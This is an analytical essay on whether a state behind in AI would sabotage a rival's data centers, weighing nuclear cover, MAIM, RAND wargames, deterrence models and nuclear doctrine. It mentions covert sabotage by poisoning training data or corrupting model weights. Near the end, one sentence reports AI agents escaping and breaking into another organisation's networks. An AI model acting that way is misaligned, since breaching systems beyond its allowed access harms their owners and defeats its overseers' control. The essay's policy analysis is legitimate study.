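An attack on chip production would delay a company's growth without destroying the machines it already has. A company whose computing quadruples every year will, a year from now, get three-quarters of its computing from chips it does not yet have. If deliveries stopped for six months and then resumed at the old pace, the company would reach every later fleet size six months late, and it could not catch up just by working harder. For a leading company this would be worse than losing its largest site, but causing it would take more than a small fire. Factories have chips in progress and buyers hold some stock, so a brief stoppage might not be noticeable. A long one would affect every customer at once, and Taiwan, the US government and much of the world would be looking for whoever did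 it.

### Delay compared with the gap

China is the likeliest challenger to the United States in AI. Epoch's researchers estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Estimates for Russia vary much more. Sberbank, a bank that is Yandex's main rival in AI and so has reason to understate the lag, puts Russian developers six to nine months behind the United States and China, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. A Kremlin-aligned university put the lag at up to three to five years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

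Destroying one large site would not close a seven-month gap. Even a company that lost all its machines would need only about three months to catch up if its new chips kept coming. If the rival's computing were not growing, closing the gap would require the attacker to destroy 60 percent of it and keep that share offline for a year. The attacker could also strike repeatedly, but the earlier worked example suggested that its expected gain shrinks quickly when it does. An attacker only a month or two behind could draw level with one successful attack, provided it kept working at full speed in the meantime.

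Wrecking a one-gigawatt AI site would do far more damage than the attacks that governments have let pass. An estimate in Hindustan Times puts the cost of AI capacity at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so the loss would be about five times the damage NotPetya did worldwide.

The lagging state would also have to slow more than one company. Epoch's estimates of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 overlap, and Anthropic and Meta each had more than half as much as OpenAI. If a fire at Abilene delayed OpenAI by two months, the United States would still have Google's models, and the saboteur would have barely narrowed the gap between the two countries.

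## Would a lagging power choose sabotage, nuclear threats or neither?

One successful attack would probably delay a leading AI company by two weeks to five months. A lagging state would have to weigh that delay against what it might gain from a nuclear threat, or from doing neither and instead copying the leader, bargaining for limits or relying on its arsenal for safety. A nuclear threat looks like the worst option. Whether sabotage is better than doing neither depends mostly on what the lagging state's leaders think a rival's lead would do to them.

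### What a nuclear threat could achieve

A government that threatened nuclear war unless its rival stopped training a model would be demanding that the rival give up something it was already doing and thought vital. Such demands have a poor record. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon notes that the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet that advantage has given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons.

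A threat can still work if the side making it cares more about the outcome. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win. He compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A lagging state might accept a lot of risk if it thought its survival depended on halting a rival's AI. But so would the leader, if its government expected AI to decide the balance of power.

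A lagging state that made a nuclear threat would also struggle to check whether its rival had complied. A company could move a training run to another site or describe it as something else. After the threat, the lagging state would be the first suspect whenever a data center caught fire, so it would lose much of the deniability that makes sabotage attractive.

Fearon expects nuclear weapons to be more useful in defense. If a state with advanced AI tried to coerce a nuclear power over something important enough, the target could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war or even by using a few weapons. A lagging state might therefore do better to save its nuclear threats until its rival made demands, when the threats would be easier to believe.

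### Does a lagging state need to act at all?

If Fearon is right, a lagging power has much less motive for sabotage. He argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a country from invasion by a rival with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and he extends the argument to superintelligence. Before nuclear weapons, a country needed wealth, a large population or a strong ally to resist a great power. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Likewise, an AI boom that made the United States many times richer than Russia would not let American troops march on Moscow.

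AGI could end this protection only by enabling a first strike that destroyed nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon doubts it would do either. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right with no chance of a realistic rehearsal, and the enemy could add decoys or move its weapons at random. Russia could even put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. A perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in or delivered to a port by an underwater drone.

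Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety take the opposite view in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, less through any single weapon than by inventing and fielding new ones faster than anyone else. Fearon answers that even a brilliant design must be funded and built, and people trained to use it, which takes time and gives the other side a chance to respond. He admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash a country's leaders. Nobody can test either view yet, but Fearon's depends on fewer inventions that don't yet exist.

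Even if Fearon is right, a secure arsenal protects a state mainly from conquest. He accepts that AI could help one side take or hold what he calls marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If the United States had the same technology, it might end China's hopes of taking the island. So a Chinese leader could agree with Fearon about conquest and still find an American lead intolerable.

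What leaders believe may matter more than who is right. In another chapter of the same volume, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller examines preventive attack, an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. The AI race would lead to one only if it gave leaders a motive and they decided that force was a good idea. Mueller lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect from AGI, any of which could supply the motive: irresistible offensive power, invulnerability to attack, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate other countries' politics. The decision then depends on the chance of success, the likely punishment, how easily the victim could identify the attacker, and how bad the future looks without an attack. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse.

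A state that already had AGI might also attack to keep its advantage. Mueller cites a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on this possibility. The lagging state may therefore fear sabotage as well as being left behind.

The earlier worked example shows how much the decision to sabotage depends on the harm the attacker fears. The attacker had an even chance of success and expected to lose 18 from limited retaliation, so success had to be worth more than 36. Success is worth the harm a dominant rival would do multiplied by how much the delay lowers the chance of that harm. If one delay lowers the chance by 5 percentage points, the harm has to exceed 36 ÷ 0.05 = 720. In the example, unrestricted retaliation meant a loss of 200, so the attacker would have to think a rival's dominance more than three times as bad as that. A leader who expects subjugation might think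 so, but one who shares Fearon's view probably would not.

### MAIM and its ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will choose sabotage. It reasons that a state with sole control of superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, and that a state that lost control of it would threaten everybody, so rivals would disable the project before either could happen. Because every government can foresee this, none would dare to bid openly for dominance. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

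They describe increasingly severe attacks that a state could try if milder ones failed. The right-hand column gives a rough judgment of how well the attacker could hide.

| Rung | Examples | Could the attacker stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' messages; hacking their phones | Usually |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run; making chips fail more often; stealing a model | Often, at least for a while |
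| Overt cyberattack | Disabling cooling or power; deleting code | The damage is obvious, the culprit may not be |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or the power plants that supply them | Not with missiles, perhaps with arson |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers; threatening targets unrelated to AI | No |

Hendrycks and colleagues favor less escalatory forms of sabotage, such as poisoning training data, corrupting a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or interfering with the software that handles faulty chips. Training results are hard to predict even without sabotage, so engineers might attribute a disappointing model to bad luck.

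A saboteur might also hide behind its rival's citizens. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games in which China stirred up American anger over AI and job losses, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players struggled to tell domestic protest from foreign influence and to agree on who was responsible in time to respond.

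MAIM involves the same acts as quiet sabotage under nuclear cover, but the threat must be known in advance to deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues want each government's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, partly so that the victim will not mistake an attack on a data center for the start of a war. A saboteur relying on nuclear cover would say nothing beforehand and deny everything afterward, counting on the victim's fear of nuclear war to limit its response.

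Critics have compared MAIM unfavorably with nuclear deterrence, in which each side can reliably retaliate against a known attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution, because a state sabotages a project it considers dangerous, whether or not that state has been attacked. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a deterrent, but it doesn't address how the sabotaged state would respond, which a lagging state would have to predict before acting.

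### Knowing what to attack, and when

A government can stop a dangerous project only if it can tell that the project is dangerous. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that states can't observe one another's AI progress well, and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues warn that bad intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both points but say the danger comes from building superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that MAIM would encourage inspections and other ways to reassure rivals.

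Inspections do not help a leader who has to decide before any exist. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying would be easy, since one undisclosed flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to expose most AI companies. But training is unpredictable, which helps a saboteur hide and would also hamper a spy. A spy who read every message at a company might learn only that its engineers were unsure how good the next model would be.

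Leaders may favor sabotage even when they have poor information. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes six RAND exercises held in 2025 in which the United States appeared to be the lagging state. The players, some of them former senior officials, acted as the president's top security advisers. In the scenario, American intelligence had learned of a Chinese AI system that could find and repair software flaws very quickly, and the United States was losing its long-standing access to Chinese networks. The players felt they had little reliable information about the Chinese system or the progress of comparable American models. Many still argued for sabotaging the system or using whatever access remained, and several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". Others suggested stealing the model.

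Those exercises point to a problem that MAIM's critics have mostly left aside, which is that better AI helps the leader find and fix the software flaws that a lagging state's hackers need. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI to make cyberattacks far more powerful, mainly by doing work that now requires scarce human experts. The state with the best AI would presumably benefit first. The longer the lagging state waited to be sure it needed to attack, the less able it might be to do so.

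A lagging power would also have to decide when to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose acting against an "intelligence recursion", defined as fully autonomous AI research and development. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years, and that better monitoring could let states agree on earlier warning signs.

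They also defend vague limits by comparison with cyberattacks. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly where that limit lies, and no cyberattack has brought down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a state that threatens retaliation can wait for the other side to do something terrible, while a state that plans to strike first has to choose when. Companies hand research over to AI gradually, and from outside, a laboratory where AI does nearly all the research would look much like one where it does all of it. If the lagging state struck too early, the company would have time to rebuild before the breakthrough, but if it waited, the breakthrough might already have happened.

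### Too many targets, and a rival that may not stop

Sabotage would be easiest against a single giant project. Hendrycks and colleagues developed much of their argument against an American proposal for a government-run "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, which they imagine as a desert compound that satellites could easily see. Actual AI computing is much more spread out, and most of it lies outside the 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks.

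Hendrycks and his co-authors stress that each data center is vulnerable because it is too large and hot to bury easily. By their estimate, building underground would take three to five times as long and raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But disabling a hundred sites would still take a hundred attacks. Agents could not burn down that many without getting caught, and neither Russia nor China could easily hit them all across the American interior with conventional missiles. Nuclear weapons could destroy them all, but using them would start the war that sabotage was supposed to avoid. Mueller similarly thinks that crippling American AI with physical attacks would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks".

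A lagging state would therefore do better to corrupt one company's training run than to try to destroy a country's computing capacity, but the companies it did not attack would carry on.

The leader may also refuse to stop. Rehman and his colleagues point out that a state that gives up its AI program to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose program saboteurs wreck. Let *W* be the value the leading state puts on finishing its project, *m* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *K* the other costs it would suffer by continuing. It will continue if

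(1 − m)W > K.

Even if sabotage had a 90 percent chance of working, the leader would continue unless *K* was more than a tenth of *W*. A threat only to wreck the project adds little to *K* beyond the money already at risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping the project. The leader would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it knew that rivals would specifically attack a recursion, it might choose a safer method. If it hardened its sites and refused to talk, other states would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. They doubt that any government expecting all this would continue at any cost.

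Some of those measures would raise *K*, but the largest increases come from the top of the ladder, where the attacker threatens things unrelated to AI and the leader's own arsenal becomes a serious obstacle. A lagging state that stays on the lower rungs should expect its rival to keep going, so it would have to attack repeatedly, and the earlier example suggests that each attack would achieve less than the last.

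### Trading a rook for a queen

Mueller thinks threatening to retaliate in kind might not deter a lagging state from sabotaging the leader's AI infrastructure. The leader's AI program is the one likely to win, so the leader has more to lose, and the lagging state might gladly accept damage to its own program in exchange for damage to the leader's.

Suppose two states are racing for a single prize worth 100, and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning it. The leader's program is then worth 80 and the lagging state's program 20. If the attack and the retaliation destroyed both programs, the leader would lose four times as much as the lagging state. If the two states then started again with equal chances, the lagging state's prospects would have risen from 20 to 50, even though both sides had suffered the same physical damage.

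The argument assumes that the two sides would recover equally fast, but Yandex's trouble replacing its chips under sanctions suggests otherwise. A lagging state under export controls might end an even exchange of attacks further behind than it began. The argument also covers only the effects on the AI race. Banks, hospitals and government offices run on data centers too, and a country can be behind in frontier AI and still depend heavily on data centers.

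The uneven exchange applies best to a state that has little computing to lose, can replace it, and believes the race will soon produce a permanent winner. Russia has little to lose but can't replace it. China is probably better able to replace its computing, but has far more to lose. Mueller concludes that a victim would have to threaten more than equivalent damage, although an attacker may doubt a threat to escalate.

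### Copying the leader instead

Mueller also describes a Chinese strategy that would make sabotage pointless. China's leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then follow quickly, expecting to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system that a private company had built. A state with this plan would want American laboratories to keep working and would focus on stealing their results.

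Espionage and sabotage often begin with the same intrusion, so a state may have to choose between them. Hackers who corrupt a training run are likely to lose their access once the company investigates, as Lindsay and Gartzke's account of online deception would predict. For a fast follower, covert access to a leading laboratory is worth more than delaying it by a few weeks. A stolen model also remains useful after the effect of a delay has faded.

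With Chinese models only about seven months behind, following the leader may look safe to Beijing. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this would change if a rival automated AI research, because the rival could then pull so far ahead that measuring the gap in months would no longer be useful. Following also depends on being able to steal or imitate the leader's work. If American companies shut Chinese spies out completely, Beijing would lose one of its better reasons not to sabotage them.

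### What games and models predict

Game theorists have reached opposite conclusions about whether restraint is rational. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the American-Chinese race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth in the model, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

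The results depend on the payoffs and on how long the players expect the game to last. Suppose that in each round both states get 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. In a single round, each state does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1). Now suppose that after each round there is a chance *d* of another, and that after any act of sabotage both states sabotage in every later round. The expected total is 3 ÷ (1 − *d*) from continued restraint and 4 + 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) from sabotaging first. Restraint is at least as good when *d* is 0.5 or more.

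If AGI ends the game, *d* is the chance that it has not arrived by the next round. A round has to last long enough for the victim to identify the saboteur and respond. After NotPetya, formal blame alone took about eight months. With eight-month rounds, restraint would break down once either government thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive before the next round. In his fuller models, Root finds that repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. Cumulative dangers that threaten both sides, such as misuse of AI or systems that escape control, could create conditions for cooperation.

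RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reports a similar effect of timing in a more detailed model. As AGI seems to get closer, less time remains to punish a cheat, so verification becomes less effective. A government also cannot prove that it is keeping an agreement if it does not know what its own AI companies are doing. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors combining mutual restraint with assurances and greater resilience. Such agreements would be easiest to make while AGI still seemed distant, but governments would then feel the least need for them.

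Models rely on assumed payoffs that real leaders might not recognize, and role-playing games can test some of those assumptions. RAND designed the game Breakwater to study when competitors in the AI race would resort to cyberattacks or military force, how their beliefs about the timing of AI progress would affect the risks they took, and what would make the competition more or less stable. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes its findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they are not yet strong evidence for any of the options.

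### How the choice might look from each capital

| Option | Credibility | Visibility | Cost to the lagging state | Most it could plausibly achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threat | Low, unless its survival is at stake | Known at least to the rival | Small if the rival ignores it, catastrophic if carried out | A pause that is hard to check |
| Covert sabotage | Needs none, since it makes no threat | Hidden at first, less so when repeated | Limited retaliation; lost access for spies | A delay of weeks or months for one company |
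| Open strikes | High once they begin | Obvious | Possibly a major war | A longer delay across several sites |
| Copying | Needs none | Mostly hidden | Small | Staying a few months behind |
| Bargaining | Depends on verification | Open | Limits on its own program | A slower race for both sides |

Copying is working for Beijing, and sabotage would put its own large AI sector at risk. Diplomacy has also become a better option. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, noted in August that the American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Chinese leaders would have the strongest reason to change course if they believed that American companies were about to automate AI research and that spies could no longer keep up. Mueller notes that they might also attack AI infrastructure during a war over Taiwan,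 for reasons that had little to do with the AI race.

Russia has less to lose from retaliation in kind, and it has already paid amateurs to start fires in Europe. But it is too far behind for a few months' delay to help it catch up, and slowing American companies could let China take the lead. Russia would gain from sabotage mainly by making it more painful for the United States to pursue policies that Russia opposes, which is also the most likely explanation for its fires in Europe. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. That seems unlikely if Russian leaders trust their nuclear arsenal as much as Fearon thinks they could.

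Washington has more alternatives than either, but it may also be the most tempted to use force. The players who faced a Chinese lead in RAND's exercises leaned toward sabotage, and the American analyst Jacob Stokes has written that if China were close to reaching AGI first, the United States should consider military strikes on the data centers involved. In the closest precedent, however, the United States held back. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It decided against this even though China did not yet have a bomb to deter an attack, and China tested its first weapon in 1964.

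## When would the nuclear cover fail, and what can the target do?

A lagging state that sabotaged a rival's AI program would be counting on the rival to treat the damage as a limited loss. Its nuclear cover would fail if the rival retaliated heavily anyway. This is more likely if the rival thinks its survival depends on the program, if people die, or if the attacks continue. The rival might also strike before the sabotage happens.

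### How a limited attack stops being limited

In the earlier worked example, heavy retaliation was worth 40 more to the victim than a limited reply, so the victim would accept up to 0.4 extra percentage points of nuclear risk. Now suppose its leaders believe that the AI race will settle the balance of power for good, and that they can keep their lead only by wrecking the attacker's program. If that makes heavy retaliation worth 500 more, they would accept up to 5 extra percentage points, and the same arsenal would protect the attacker much less.

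This applies better to China than to Russia, because wrecking Chinese data centers might preserve an American lead in AI that Russia cannot threaten.

The attacker may also think its survival is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other states could regard building superintelligence as an act of war. A lagging state that took this view would see its sabotage as self-defense, while the leader would see it as an attack on the program its future depended on. Each would expect its threats to be believed because it would think it was defending itself.

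Deaths could turn a limited attack into a major crisis even if neither government held such beliefs. Biden's aides warned Moscow about mass casualties rather than burned parcels. A saboteur can choose a building that usually has few people in it but can't be sure who will be inside or what else the damage will affect. A substation that feeds a data center may also feed a hospital, and a chip factory has thousands of workers and large stocks of toxic gas.

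The location of the attack matters too. Most of the largest data centers are in the United States, so a direct attack on the American lead would usually hit American soil. A lagging state might prefer a site in the Gulf or a chip factory in Taiwan, where Washington would be retaliating on someone else's behalf. But an explosion at a Taiwanese factory could look like the start of an invasion.

Repeated small attacks give the victim more reason to retaliate heavily. Suppose that each attack costs the victim 30 and that heavy retaliation would end the campaign. If the victim expects no further attacks, heavy retaliation saves it nothing. If it expects six more, heavy retaliation saves 180, and the victim would accept up to 1.8 percentage points of extra nuclear risk. India's responses hardened in a similar way over two decades. The saboteur can't easily tell which attack will provoke heavy retaliation,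 since that attack may be no bigger than the first.

The AI leader might attack first. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state can defend itself by destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival uses them, or even develops them. A preemptive attack, which forestalls one already coming, may be legal, but a merely preventive attack usually isn't. The leader might wipe the servers that a rival's hackers use, so that the rival would lose access to the leader's networks just when it wanted to use it. MAIM would make attacking first more tempting, because it calls for each state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge.

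### What nuclear doctrine says about attacks on infrastructure

None of the three largest nuclear powers has published a rule on whether it would use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on data centers. But their declared policies indicate how severe a non-nuclear attack would have to be before they considered using nuclear weapons, and the United States has kept the most discretion.

The American wording changed most in 2018. The Obama administration's 2010 review had said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, the first Trump administration's 2018 review added that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The 2018 review defined the term to include attacks on the population or infrastructure of the United States and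 its allies, and on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems.

President Biden had pledged to keep nuclear weapons only for deterring or answering nuclear attacks. But his administration's 2022 review said they also deterred "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", as quoted in TheBlaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats*. Though narrow, this wording still allows a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack.

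In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no formal review because the first Trump administration's policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The Pentagon instead began a less formal "nuclear strategy review". In August Colby called for limited nuclear options suited to regional crises in which American stakes are "non-existential" (Arms Control Association, 2026). The head of US Strategic Command said that declaratory policy had not changed (Breaking Defense, 2026). IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* describes the work as internal planning, not adopted policy.

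If Washington adopted limited options of this kind, a nuclear response to something short of national disaster would become somewhat easier to believe. That would weaken the cover of a state that sabotaged American data centers and strengthen American cover if the United States were the saboteur.

Russia's doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use against conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version required that such aggression threaten the existence of the state. Both versions also allow nuclear use if an enemy attacks critical state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Ordinary commercial data centers fall well outside these conditions, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian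 drones shut down Yandex's sites.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". If Washington believed the pledge, a Chinese saboteur would have no nuclear cover against conventional retaliation. China's cover therefore depends on Americans doubting the pledge. Many do, especially if U.S. strikes might hit Chinese nuclear forces by mistake.

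| State | Declared condition for nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack | If a rival sabotages its data centers | If it is the saboteur and the victim retaliates conventionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Extreme circumstances, including strategic attacks on infrastructure | One burned site almost certainly falls short; a national blackout might not | Heavy strikes on American infrastructure could qualify |
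| Russia | Critical threat to sovereignty or territory, or to its ability to retaliate | Falls short unless nuclear command depends on the site | Strikes on a few sites fall short; an invasion would not |
| China | None | No nuclear response promised | No cover if the victim believes the pledge |

A government can depart from its declared policy in a crisis, so these conditions are only a rough guide. Mueller is certain that some attacks are too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, but he doubts that anyone, including the state under attack, knows in advance where that threshold lies.

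### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller sorts the ways a target can discourage attacks on its AI program into three strategies. The target can protect the program so that attacks fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure rivals so that they feel less need to attack.

Protection includes shooting down drones, hiding or disguising important sites, hardening buildings and software, vetting staff, and keeping spare capacity at home or in allied countries. It works even if the target can't identify the attacker or make a believable threat. But the target pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Hiring amateurs to start fires costs very little, and Mueller notes that an attacker may try an attack that costs almost nothing even if its chance of success is minuscule.

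Companies may also refuse to pay for protection that slows their work. Mueller recommends that defenders imitate a determined attacker when they test their systems, because the worst weaknesses may not be the obvious ones.

Threats cost less up front, at least for a country that already has strong armed forces. A defender can inflict heavy losses on an invading army, but a saboteur risks few of its own people, so the victim has to threaten the attacking state itself. A government can make the threat more credible by committing to it publicly, so that backing down would hurt it politically.

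Governments also have to decide how precisely to state their limits. A precise limit is easier to believe, but it lets a saboteur work out how much damage it can do safely. A vague limit might make the saboteur more cautious, or convince it that no limit exists. Mueller adds that American and Russian leaders have often failed to follow through on such commitments in the past decade.

Protection and threats strengthen each other. In the earlier worked example, the attacker had an even chance of success and valued success at 100. The table, which leaves out nuclear risk, shows how far that value would have to fall before sabotage was no longer worthwhile.

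| Chance of identifying the attacker | Cost of limited retaliation | Sabotage stops paying if success is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 72 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 96 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 108 |

In the first row, protection alone would have to cut the value of a successful attack by almost two-thirds to deter sabotage. In the third, a cut of just over 4 percent is enough because detective work is better and the limited reply is stronger. In the fourth, sabotage isn't worthwhile even without extra protection.

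Reassurance is meant to make the lagging state less afraid of falling behind. The options Mueller considers include joint projects between American and Chinese companies, more openness about what laboratories are building, and international development with allies who might restrain the United States. He warns that rivals tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and will trust actions over words. Promises work best when the benefits last only as long as both sides keep their word.

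He also advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces. The US government can do little about this, because AI companies make large claims to attract investors. The newsletter Import AI describes a related dilemma in its discussion of a RAND paper on preventive attack. The paper suggests that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, so briefing them fully about the technology might increase the danger.

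The target's strategies can conflict. A country can't make its data centers invulnerable and also reassure rivals by leaving those centers open to attack, as MAIM in effect proposes. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also helps it build better hacking tools. The missiles and cyber units that make retaliation credible also make a rival fear a first strike, and a preemptive attack would confirm that fear.

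Some measures avoid these conflicts. Mueller thinks being able to trace an attack is useful whatever else a country does, and that spare computing capacity threatens nobody, though it costs money. He recommends both, along with talks between the United States and China.

### Should data centers be far from cities?

Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to build large AI sites away from population centers, so that an attack on one would kill few people and be less likely to start a war. But Mueller lists placing potential targets near civilians as one way to make limited retaliation more credible, because an attack would then be more likely to cause escalation. American troops in Cold War Europe served a similar purpose.

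Building at remote sites limits the consequences of an attack, but building near people may prevent the attack, because the saboteur has to worry about killing residents and provoking a much stronger response. For a state relying on nuclear cover, a remote site is the better target, because its rival might decide that a fire that kills nobody isn't worth a confrontation with a nuclear power.

But building near cities uses residents as hostages to strengthen a threat, and they are harmed if the threat fails. It also does nothing to deter an attacker who corrupts a training run, since that kills nobody wherever the machines are. An arsonist could avoid killing residents by burning a transformer several miles from the town.

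Remote siting therefore looks like the better policy, provided the target finds another way to make retaliation believable. In practice, companies choose sites mainly for power, land and speed.

### The Rideout strategy

In the Cold War, a government with second-strike capability could ride out a nuclear attack instead of launching at the first warning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI while keeping as many choices as possible open for later, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

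According to an unsigned online critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous applications. They also reject large attacks on AI infrastructure, partly because they doubt that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI.

Spreading computing across more sites would reduce what a saboteur could gain. By the earlier estimates, an attack on the largest site would delay a developer with 40 percent of its computing there about three times as long as a developer with 14 percent. If the first developer spread its computing as thinly as the second, the delay would fall by about two-thirds. In the worked example, that reduction would be just enough to make sabotage no longer worthwhile, if the attacker valued success in proportion to the delay.

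Spreading AI infrastructure across many smaller sites requires more guards, network links and spare equipment, and makes it harder for engineers to train one model across distant buildings. The critique calls this a direct tax on innovation and questions Frelinger and Mueller's claim that the strategy is relatively cheap. Companies racing one another may also decide that the risk of sabotage is too small to justify the delay.

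The critique also argues that Beijing might see hardened American sites as preparation for a conflict. It might, but bunkers and backup sites are less alarming than long-range missiles. A more serious objection is that AI might begin improving itself so fast that a state could survive an attack and still never catch up. This would undermine the strategy most if the United States were behind, because protecting data centers preserves most of a leader's lead but doesn't help a lagging state catch up.

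### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. Each government announced the channel in a single sentence that did not define what counts as an incident.

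By late November there was no public sign that the US-China alert channel was in use. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting it up so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as still in development and said it would cover incidents involving each country's own models. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials still had to settle the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The two leaders were due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

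Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this commitment. Even if it were binding, it would not restrain a lagging state whose human leaders ordered the sabotage.

The channel would help most with accidents. If a company's AI agents escaped and broke into networks in the other country, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the government responsible could report it before the victim blamed a foreign intelligence service. A guilty government could make the same claim, so a warning would be most convincing if it arrived before the victim had noticed the damage and came with technical evidence.

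Washington may not have that evidence in time. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal body that tests AI models has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Chinese officials have more power over companies, but several agencies share responsibility for AI.

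After sabotage, the channel could still keep a limited reply from escalating. The victim could use it to tell the attacker what the reply had hit, why, and that it was over. India and Pakistan arranged their 2025 ceasefire by telephone while their governments were still publicly disputing who had started the fighting.

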